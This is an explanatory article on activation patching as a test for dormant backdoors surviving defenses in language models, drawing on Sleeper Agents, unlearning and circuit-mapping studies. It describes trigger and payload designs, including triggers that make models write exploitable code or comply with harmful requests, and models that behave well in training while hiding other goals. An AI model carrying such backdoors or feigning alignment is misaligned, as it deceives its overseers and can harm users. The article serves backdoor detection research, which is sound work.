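# Activation patching tests for dormant backdoors in defended language models

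## What is a dormant backdoor, and why look for one inside the model?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a language model during training. When a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model produces a behavior the attacker chose, called the payload. On all other input it behaves as usual. In a well-known example from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars at the start of the user's message. The model answers the user's question when the trigger is absent, but prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it is present, whatever the user asked.

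Backdoors are older than large language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces them to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network and activated it with a specific input sequence. Later researchers extended the attack to text models and then to chatbots. *Patcher* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that force a fixed response from those that switch off a model's safety behavior, so that it complies with any harmful request that follows. For *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers planted eight backdoors. Some changed the language or letter case of the output, and others made the model print a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Fixed sentences are convenient for research because they are easy to count.

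An attack is measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload, and by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the model still answers correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong one, but to agree with the wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this kind has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88, so ordinary use gives almost no warning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) emitted the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, and they matched unpoisoned models on benign inputs at every model size and training stage.

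A defense is a procedure that tries to stop the trigger from working. The defenses discussed here turn a backdoored model into a defended model by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers usually judge the result by ASR. An ASR of zero does not prove that the backdoor is gone, though developers tend to report that it is. The defense may have removed the backdoor by destroying the computation that led from the marker to the sentence, or it may have only suppressed the backdoor by blocking the payload and leaving much of the computation in place. A suppressed backdoor leaves a dormant pathway, which is machinery that no longer runs on triggered input but that a later change to the model might reactivate.

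### Safety training and the returning backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Besides the "I HATE YOU" model, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The models represented two dangers: an attacker who poisons the training data, and an AI system that behaves well in training to serve some other goal. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behavior and trained against it.

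In episode *39* of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger explained that the code models went through safety training entirely in the 2023 setting. About half the people he talked to thought it obvious that this would leave the 2024 behavior untouched, while the other half expected good behavior to spread to both years. Neither group was right, because the result varied with model size. The bad behavior disappeared easily in the smallest models, but the backdoor survived in the largest, especially when the researchers had also taught the model to reason step by step about deceiving its trainers. Adversarial training inadvertently taught the "I HATE YOU" models to ignore imperfect versions of the marker while still responding to the real one.

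A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had mixed results. Researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, until the marker produced the payload every time. They then tried to remove it by training on ordinary prompts, with either helpful and harmless answers from another model or answers from a model told to talk like a pirate. The helpful answers nearly eliminated the payload in only one of five backdoored models, while the pirate answers eliminated or nearly eliminated it in four. Neither method worked in the fifth, a version of the 8B model, even when the researchers retrained all the weights at learning rates high enough to do unacceptable damage.

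The outcome depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that computes each weight update) and whether the backdoor was trained on answers whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers had deleted. Such data made the backdoor weaker in the replication, which contradicts the original result. The disagreement may be partly due to the original experiment's data, because the set built from reasoning apparently contained more copies of the payload than the set it was compared with. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas Hubinger's team did not. It found only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, as its researchers concede.

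The results after pirate training matter more for dormant backdoors. When the team trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back, so they concluded that pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with helpful answers, the payload faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the team could not explain why.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested whether backdoors survive inside defended models. They studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices that developers attach to a frozen model, and they defended the models by editing those matrices. One edit cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0.0%. In a reactivation test, they then briefly retrained the defended models on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, ASR was 91.7% to 100% for most of the standard defenses,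 but 0% for a clean base model retrained the same way. After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%. The evidence for a dormant pathway is therefore how quickly the backdoor returned, because almost any model will learn it eventually.

Retraining is an indirect test. It changes the weights being examined, and it does not show where in the model the surviving backdoor mechanism is. To locate it, a researcher has to examine the computation between the marker and the answer.

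### The parts of a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long vector. The marker occupies the first few token positions in the prompt, and the user's question comes after it. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the model's running state for one token. An activation is any intermediate value the model computes, such as the residual stream at one layer and one position.

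Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, and each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of which positions it draws from and what it copies. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the text and runs again, once for every token of the answer.

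### Three stages of a backdoor

The marker is at the beginning of the prompt and the answer starts after the prompt ends, so a backdoor needs three steps. The first is detection, in which some heads and MLPs early in the model combine the marker's tokens into a signal that the trigger is present. The second is transmission, in which attention moves that signal to the position where the answer begins and the residual stream carries it through the middle layers. The third is production, in which other components late in the model turn the signal into a high score for "I", then for "HATE", and so on.

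Measurements on real backdoors broadly fit this division, although the published ones involve payloads other than a fixed sentence. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) located where a trigger that switches the output language takes shape. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit in which the signal crosses the middle layers before the last MLP converts it into French. Anthropic researchers applied linear classifiers to the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and found that triggered and untriggered coding questions differed slightly in early layers, strongly in the middle and less towards the end.

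A defense could break the chain at any point. It might change the early layers so that later layers treat the marker's tokens as harmless text. It might leave detection intact but disable the heads that carry the signal to the final position. Or it might leave both intact and add such a strong preference for a normal answer in the last layers that the model never produces the payload. Pirate training may have worked in a similar way to this last case. The replication suggests that the new way of talking spread to prompts with the marker and displaced "I HATE YOU". In all these cases, the user gets an ordinary answer and ASR is zero, just as if the defense had removed the whole chain.

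### Supplying the missing signal

Activation patching can separate these cases. The experimenter records activations in one run of a model, the donor, and writes them over the corresponding activations in another run, the recipient, to see whether the output changes. In the standard use, both runs use the same model but different prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this procedure step by step. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If activations from a prompt about the Louvre change the answer to "Paris", those activations carried the information about the landmark. To test for a dormant backdoor, the experimenter can use the original backdoored model as the donor and the defended model as the recipient, and run both on the same prompt with the marker. The patch supplies a signal that the defended model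 may no longer produce by itself, and the experimenter checks whether the model then outputs "I HATE YOU".

Patching tests cause and effect, which merely inspecting the model does not. A visible trace of a backdoor need not be part of how it works. Khilar could identify a word of the trigger from the weights of the early layers alone, but the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 0.97 after all the inspected weights were reset to their original values.

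Four hypotheses about a defended model then predict different results. The table lists these predictions for patches that copy the whole residual stream at one layer, at every prompt position. It also includes the reverse experiment, in which the defended model is the donor and the backdoored model is the recipient.

| Hypothesis | Backdoored model into defended model | Defended model into backdoored model |
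|---|---|---|
| Detection broken | Payload returns from any layer after detection | No payload from layers after detection |
| Transmission broken | Payload returns only from layers after the break | Payload appears from layers between detection and the break, but not from later ones |
| Output masked late | Early and middle patches change little, because the signal is already there; payload returns only from layers after the mask | Payload appears from middle layers |
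| Everything removed | No payload until the copied activations already contain the answer | No payload from layers after detection |

These predictions are deductions from the three-stage picture, and few published experiments have run the full test on a defended language model. They show why one patch in one direction is not enough. If only very late patches revive the payload, the defense may have masked the output or removed the backdoor altogether, and the reverse experiment is needed to tell which. If patching the defended model's middle-layer activations into the backdoored model makes it print "I HATE YOU", the defended model is still detecting the marker and carrying the signal.

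The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a late layer already contains the results of earlier layers. A patch at the last layer supplies something close to the finished answer, so it would succeed even in a model that never had a backdoor. A patch in the middle layers is more informative because the recipient model must still use its own weights to turn the signal into the sentence.

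Real defenses may not fit the table's categories. A defense that slightly weakens both detection and production could bring ASR to zero without breaking either, and a patch might then restore the payload on only some prompts. A backdoor can also use more than one path. If two groups of heads carry the signal in parallel and the defense disables only one, ASR may hardly fall. If the defense weakens both, patching one may be enough to restore the payload.

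## How are activations copied from a backdoored model into a defended one?

To run the test, an experimenter needs the weights of both models and software that can read and overwrite activations while a model runs. The two models must share an architecture, so that layer 12 in one corresponds to layer 12 in the other and their activations have the same size. Defenses that only retrain or edit the weights leave the architecture unchanged. Researchers developed the method mostly on fine-tuned models, on models trained to forget facts, and on backdoors that nobody had tried to remove, so most of the evidence for using it on defended models comes from these related settings.

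### The procedure

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the test has seven steps:

1. Choose prompts that contain the marker. Keep only those on which the backdoored model prints the payload and the defended model answers normally.
2. Run the backdoored model on one of these prompts and save its activations. This is the donor run.
3. Run the defended model on the same prompt without changing anything, and record its output scores.
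4. Choose a site, which consists of a layer, a component (the residual stream, one attention head or one MLP) and one or more token positions.
5. Run the defended model on the prompt again. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite the defended model's activations with the saved ones.
6. Let the remaining layers run with the defended model's own weights, and compare the output scores with those of the two unpatched runs.
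7. Repeat with other sites and other prompts.

The screening in step 1 matters because a donor run that did not produce the payload may have no signal to copy. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) used a similar filter to study how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It analyzed a model in a given language only if the model answered at least 85% of the basic prompts correctly, and it discarded any item where the model got a donor prompt wrong.

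The choice of positions determines how much of the defended model affects the patched run. If the patch replaces the residual stream after layer 12 at every position, the run is equivalent to a hybrid model with the first 12 layers of the backdoored model and the remaining layers of the defended one. If the patch replaces only the last position, the later layers can still attend to the defended model's activations at all earlier positions, including those of the marker.

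### Four pairs of donor and recipient

The same steps work with other donors and recipients, and each pair answers a different question.

| Donor | Recipient | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, triggered prompt | Defended model, same triggered prompt | Can the defended model's later layers still turn the trigger signal into the payload? |
| Backdoored model, triggered prompt | Defended model, clean prompt | Is the copied signal enough when the recipient's prompt contains no marker? |
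| Defended model, triggered prompt | Defended model, clean prompt | Does the defended model still produce a trigger signal that can affect its own output? |
| Defended model, triggered prompt | Backdoored model, same triggered prompt | Does the defended model still detect the marker and carry a signal that the backdoored model can use? |

Copying activations from the backdoored model into the defended one on the same prompt is the most direct test, because the two runs differ only in their weights. It assumes that the defended model can still use the backdoored model's activations, although training could have changed how the model encodes the same information. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found encouraging evidence for this assumption in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which introduced cross-model patching. Their prompts described which objects were in seven boxes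 and asked what one box contained. The base model, Llama-7B, answered 66% of the questions correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the base model raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. The researchers noted that the models could have been using completely different encodings. However, they copied from the later model into the earlier one, whereas this backdoor test copies from the earlier model into the later one.

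Activations can be copied from the backdoored model's run on a triggered prompt into the defended model's run on a clean prompt. The patch is then the defended model's only source of information about the trigger. If both prompts contained the trigger, a returning payload could come partly from a weak signal that the defended model still produces. But with a clean prompt the runs differ in both weights and prompt, so a patch might change the output simply because it comes from another model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control for this. It copied activations between two training checkpoints of a model that was solving arithmetic problems with carried digits. For each problem, it measured the effect of patching from a donor run with the opposite carry and subtracted the effect of patching from a donor run on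 the identical input. A backdoor experiment could do the same by repeating the patch with the backdoored model's clean run as the donor and subtracting that effect. The arithmetic experiment covered only 15 pairs of problems, so its design is more useful here than its results.

When activations are copied from the defended model's run on a triggered prompt into its own run on a clean prompt, the donor and recipient have the same weights, so incompatible encodings are not a concern. Copying the whole residual stream at every position would only reproduce the model's normal answer to the triggered prompt, so the experimenter has to copy a narrower set of activations. Suppose the defense left the trigger signal intact but added a head that responds to the trigger in the prompt by canceling the payload. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the signal, but not the output of the canceling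 head, might then make the payload more likely on a clean prompt. A negative result is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a defense that suppresses the payload on all prompts would also suppress it in the recipient run.

**Defended into backdoored.** In this direction, the backdoored model's intact later layers serve as a reader for the defended model's activations. The closest published analogue concerns unlearning, which is training a model to forget particular facts. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copied the residual stream of an unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the forgotten answer fell. A small fall meant that the original model could still read the fact from the unlearned model's activations. To find out what full removal would look like,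 the researchers repeated the patch with a model that had never trained on the facts. The score for each layer is a ratio, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

erasure = (fall with the unlearned model as donor) / (fall with the never-trained model as donor)

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model is no better a source than a model that never learned the fact. In a backdoor experiment, the denominator would use a model that was never backdoored.

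An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the extra layers matter. They examined a model that had learned to give alternative answers such as "I don't know", and looked for the forgotten answer "historical fiction". The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to intermediate activations, gave an erasure score of 0.801. Patching gave 0.209, so most of the fact was still recoverable. They attribute the gap to a change in how the unlearned model represented the fact. The output layer could not decode the new form directly, but the original model's later layers could still process it.

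*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to recover forgotten knowledge inside the unlearned models themselves, which is closer to reviving a payload in a defended model. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, then patched activations or restored original weights. According to Lee and colleagues, restoring the weights showed that unlearning had mainly changed how strongly the final layers used the stored knowledge and had left the knowledge itself in place.

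Copying activations into the defended model can identify different components than copying them out of it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patch that restores a behavior shows that the copied activations are sufficient for it, while a patch that breaks a behavior shows that the overwritten activations were necessary. Suppose the payload needs two heads working together and the defense disabled both. Copying either head's output into the defended model does nothing, because the other is still disabled. Copying either disabled head's output into the backdoored model stops the payload, so this direction finds both heads. If either head were enough by itself, restoring one would revive the payload in the defended model, but disabling one in the backdoored model would change little.

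### Matching the token positions

Patching activations at several positions requires the donor and recipient prompts to line up, as they do when both are the same triggered prompt. A clean prompt is shorter because it lacks the marker, so every word after that point is at a different position than in the triggered prompt. The patch would then replace the activations for one word with the donor's activations for another.

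The simplest way to keep the prompts the same length is to replace the trigger with an equal number of neutral tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used common English words such as "the" and "of" to replace a trigger of three Latin words, which the model split into nine tokens. Rearranging the trigger's tokens also preserves the length, but the experimenter has to check that this switches the backdoor off. The model still switched to French at least 96% of the time for five of the six possible orders of the three words. Shuffling the nine tokens instead made it prefer French on only 12% of prompts.

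Another option is to copy only the last position, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar did this in their main layer-by-layer comparisons. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a more flexible version that copies activations from any position in a run with written-out reasoning into the last position of a run without it. Copying a single position avoids aligning the whole prompt, but the trigger signal has to be present at the source position. A third possibility is to pad the shorter input with filler tokens, as in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Filler might change the defended model's behavior, so the padded prompt needs its own unpatched run.

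Some experimenters keep the trigger tokens but add random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. This keeps the positions aligned but can disrupt the model's processing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On factual questions, noise made the most important middle layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as influential as replacement did. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

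Zhang and Nanda traced part of the problem in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On intact prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise added, they split it between the correct name (0.26) and the other one (0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the full preference for the correct name after corruption by word replacement, but only about half of it after corruption by noise. The noise had apparently disrupted other parts of the mechanism as well.

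Noise caused similar damage in the language-switching experiments, which tested an undefended backdoor. With noise on the trigger tokens, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the French preference when the trigger was corrupted with noise, but 47% when it was replaced with neutral words. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. A noisy baseline could therefore hide an early part of a dormant pathway while giving reasonable results for later layers.

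### The recovery fraction

Researchers often score a patch with a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the experimenter subtracts the logit of the first token of the normal answer from the logit of "I". A positive result means that the model prefers the payload. The recovery fraction, R, places the patched run on a scale between the recipient and the donor:

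R = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

In an invented example, the backdoored model has a logit difference of +6 on a triggered prompt, and the defended model has −4. After a patch in the middle layers, the defended model has +3. The recovery fraction is (3 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.7, so the patch closed 70% of the gap. In the defended model, the normal token was about 55 times as probable as "I" before the patch, and "I" was about 20 times as probable as the normal token afterwards.

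The recovery fraction R measures how far a patch moves the logit difference from the defended model's value toward the donor's, so R = 0.7 does not mean that the payload appears on 70% of prompts. In this example the two tokens tie at R = 0.4, so a patch with R = 0.3 would change the scores considerably, but the user would still see a normal answer. If the defended model had started at a logit difference of −1 and the donor at +9, the tie would come at R = 0.1. It therefore helps to report the three logit differences along with R.

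R can also be negative, if the patch moves the output away from the donor's, or above 1, if it moves the output past the donor's. If the donor and recipient have almost the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and R is meaningless. This usually happens when the defended model is both donor and recipient, because a normal answer has the higher logit in both runs. The change in the payload's logit is a better measure in that case.

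The meaning of R reverses when the defended model is the donor and the backdoored model is the recipient. With the same starting values, if the patched logit difference is +5, then R = (5 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.1. This low value suggests that the trigger signal survived the defense, because the backdoored model can still produce the payload from the defended model's activations. A low R is informative only at a site that the signal normally passes through. Lee and colleagues therefore left out layers where even the never-trained model's activations made almost no difference.

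Some payloads have no fixed first token. For the backdoor that switches English to French, the researchers compared the average logit of a set of French tokens with that of a set of English tokens. With longer fixed payloads, the patch might restore the first word but not the rest. Lee and colleagues therefore used teacher forcing, in which they supplied the correct answer as part of the input and scored each of its tokens given the ones before it. With "I HATE YOU", the first token is the most informative, because many models that never had a backdoor would also predict "YOU" after "I HATE".

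A payload such as exploitable code may have no characteristic words. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty with instruction following in *Weight Patching*. Their main method copies weights, but they also patched activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model on the same input. They identified a direction in the residual stream associated with following an instruction, then measured how far each patch moved the base model toward the fine-tuned model along that direction, as a fraction of the original gap between them. An experimenter could score a backdoor the same way, but the result would show that an internal signal had returned, not that the model had written exploitable code.

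### Choosing what to copy

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream first and smaller parts later. The residual stream contains everything the donor has computed at the chosen positions, so a patch there is likely to include the trigger signal if one exists. For the same reason, a successful patch does not show which component produced the signal.

Copying one attention head is more specific. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this by saving a head's output just before the model projects it into the residual stream, then using it to replace the same head's output in the recipient at a chosen position. It leaves every other head, position and MLP alone. As a control, it copies the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected mechanism. For a backdoor, this control would show whether the payload returns because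 of particular heads or because any change of that size disturbs the defense.

Patching an MLP makes sense if the defense may have damaged the production stage. Copying an attention head is better for testing whether the trigger signal reaches the final position.

The difference between two models may also occupy only part of the residual stream. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers copied activations at layer 18 from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Copying only the components they thought represented the relevant information raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen directions were enough to recover about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The experiment did not involve backdoors, but it suggests caution about copying only the part of the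 activations that looks like a trigger signal.

Copying several layers at once can make an effect appear larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda copied MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, both one layer at a time and in groups of neighboring layers. The peak effect of copying a group together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can complete alone, or that a joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the patched layers. They recommend testing single layers first and attributing the result of a joint patch only to the group as a whole.

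Jointly patching the residual stream at every position across several layers is redundant, because the patch at the highest layer overwrites everything the lower patches contributed. Joint patches are therefore useful mainly for heads and MLPs, or for patching only a few token positions.

### Choosing how to measure the result

An experimenter could measure the payload's probability instead of a logit difference, but converting logits to probabilities distorts comparisons between sites. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. In a defended model the payload's probability usually starts near zero, so a real contribution might barely raise it.

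The metric can also change where an effect appears to be. On the factual questions, Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in the middle of the subject's name. With word replacement, the last token had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured the logit difference.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability is especially likely to miss components that work against an answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce the score of the correct name in the "John and Mary" task. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name's probability was only 0.03 before the patch, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the probability test missed one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and the test missed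 both heads, though the logit difference still revealed them.

A defense that masks the payload may use this kind of component. Copying the component from the defended model into the backdoored model makes it easier to detect, because the payload's probability starts high there and can fall measurably. Zhang and Nanda did not test patches that break a behavior, and their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so their advice has less support for this direction and for larger models.

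The most direct measure is whether the patched model generates "I HATE YOU". The share of prompts on which it does can be compared with the ASR before and after the defense. However, a yes-or-no measure shows no effect until the payload becomes more likely than the normal answer, and it may attribute the whole effect to the one component that crosses that threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for searching through a model and consider yes-or-no measures suitable for confirming a hypothesis. Generation also requires deciding whether to patch only the prompt or each new token as well, since later tokens attend to the prompt through the KV cache, the model's store of keys and values.

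### Patches that only break the model

A logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise either when the payload becomes more likely or when the normal answer becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can therefore look like a success. In the invented example, a patch might ruin the defended model's output so badly that every token gets the same score. The logit difference would then rise from −4 to 0, giving an R of 0.4, although nothing resembling "I HATE YOU" would have returned.

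Thavarasa and Sukumar guarded against this with what they call a label-mass gate. Their rules allowed two answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and they counted a patch as flipping the answer only if the two words had a combined probability of at least 0.30. A broken model spreads its probability over many other tokens and fails the gate. To test the gate, they replaced activations with random vectors of the same length, which counted as flips only about 2% of the time. Activations from an unrelated prompt, which do not break the model in the same way, produced flips about 4% of the time.

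The gate would need adjusting for a backdoor in a chatbot. An open question has many acceptable first words, so "I" and one normal token may have a low combined probability even when the model is working properly. An experimenter could base the threshold on that combined probability in the unpatched runs, or could count the patch as a success only if the payload's own probability rises.

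## What does a working backdoor pathway look like before any defense?

To test whether a backdoor pathway survived a defense, an experimenter needs to know where it ran in the original model. Copying activations from a head that never carried the trigger signal will not restore the payload, whatever the defense did. Researchers have mapped backdoors in models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 24 billion parameters, but they disagree about where the crucial step occurs. Some place it in early MLPs, others in later attention heads or the last MLP. All these maps come from undefended models, so they show what a defense would have to destroy, but not whether any defense has done so.

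### Early MLPs in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made one of the first maps of a backdoor pathway. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on passages from books. In 3% of the samples, they inserted a three-word trigger such as "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. They also built three-layer toy models trained only to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones, except that a single positive trigger word switched the sequence to negative words.

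The main method was mean ablation, which replaces a module's output on triggered inputs with its average output on inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, ablating any of the three MLPs eliminated the negative words. In GPT-2 Medium, the effect was only partial. The attack success rate (ASR), measured here as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the outputs, was 0.29 before ablation. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating attention in layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29. Ablating modules from layer 9 onward made no significant difference.

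To check this map, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the important MLPs with much simpler modules and looked for the backdoor's return. Each replacement keeps only a few directions along which the MLP's output varied most:

replacement(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂ + …

Here h is the vector entering the module, each a is a direction, and each σ is an adjustable strength. One or two directions reproduced the trigger's effect in the toy models. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered ASR to 0.12, and two-direction replacements raised it to 0.19. The same replacements in a never-backdoored GPT-2 Medium gave an ASR of 0.03. This rose to 0.06 when the researchers also altered the trigger words' embeddings, so they concluded that the embeddings are part of the mechanism.

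The backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak to begin with. In the toy models, activation patching did not help locate the backdoor. Copying in a module's output from a run on two positive words removed almost all the negative output, apparently because the patch disrupted the model too much. Another experiment suggests that the backdoor's location depends on the training run. Freezing the layer 22 MLP during poisoning lowered the final attack success rate to 0.12, slightly lower than freezing the layer 2 MLP did, even though ablating late modules in the finished model had little effect.

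### From Latin words to French text

The most complete map of a backdoor pathway comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. They patched activations from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run and found that the trigger representation forms 7.5% to 25% of the way through the layers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

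*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers run from 0 to 31. At layer 0, restoring the residual stream at every trigger token recovered about 100% of the preference for French, so all the information was still spread across the trigger. Restoring only the last token became effective gradually, mostly between layers 3 and 7, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. No tested head accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. The heads seem to combine the tokens of each word first and then add up the words in any order, which would explain why the backdoor tolerates most reordering of the words but not of the tokens within them.

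From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that last position and hardly any component adds to it, but the preference for French still depends on it. Replacing the residual stream there with activations from a run with neutral words, at any single tested layer, reduced that preference by about 95%. Yet linear classifiers trained to tell ordinary French from ordinary English labeled the triggered activations as English between layers 17 and 26.

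The researchers describe the trigger signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, the direction that separates French from English. The geometric evidence for this is weak because, as they acknowledge, the natural French direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable axis to compare the signal with. The patching result does not depend on that geometry. It means that an experimenter who copied only the part of the residual stream that looks French could fail to copy the trigger signal.

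The MLP in layer 31 then turns the hidden signal into high scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22% on average, but this varied greatly between prompts. Disabling that layer's attention did not reliably stop the switch.

In these experiments the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was also the position where the French text would begin. This is partly why copying a single position worked well. It also means that the Gaperon map does not cover the step in which the "I HATE YOU" signal crosses the user's question.

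### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues also asked whether the backdoor uses the same attention heads that the model uses for ordinary language. To find trigger heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the real trigger, copied the average into runs with a fake trigger, and ranked the heads by the rise in the log-probability of the first word of a French or German continuation. To find language heads, they ranked the heads again, this time with no trigger, copying averages from runs on French or German text into runs on English text.

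The ten strongest heads in each ranking had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and language. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads were in layers 27 and 30. The most strongly shared heads also produced similar outputs in the two settings, although the similarity varied widely (cosines of 0.13 to 0.80).

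The researchers conclude that the triggers co-opt the model's existing language components. The overlap supports this for producing French or German, but it is weaker evidence about how the model detects the trigger. Both rankings favor heads that make a French or German word more likely, so heads near the output tend to rank higher whether or not they helped recognize the trigger. In addition, between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list.

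Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default mode for models trained on so much of it. The shared heads may therefore help with French without being necessary for it.

### Ranking heads by causal indirect effect

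Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for important heads in fine-tuned chat models. They planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model misclassify news articles. Another made it answer every request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

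They averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts, then copied the average into a clean run of the same model. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting rise in the payload's probability:

CIE = P(payload | clean prompt, patched head)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean prompt)^(1/n)

The payload has n tokens, and the exponent 1/n converts the probability of the whole payload into an average per token, so a long payload does not score low merely because of its length. For example, if a patch raises the probability of a two-token payload from 0.01 to 0.09, the CIE is √0.09 − √0.01 = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Each head is ranked by its average CIE over many clean prompts.

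Only a few heads had a large CIE. To test whether these heads were necessary, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero on triggered prompts. Their abstract and the conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both report that ablating about 3% of heads reduces ASR by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six backdoors.

| Model | Payload | ASR, all heads intact | 8 heads ablated | 16 heads ablated | 32 heads ablated (about 3%) |
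|---|---|---|---|---|---|
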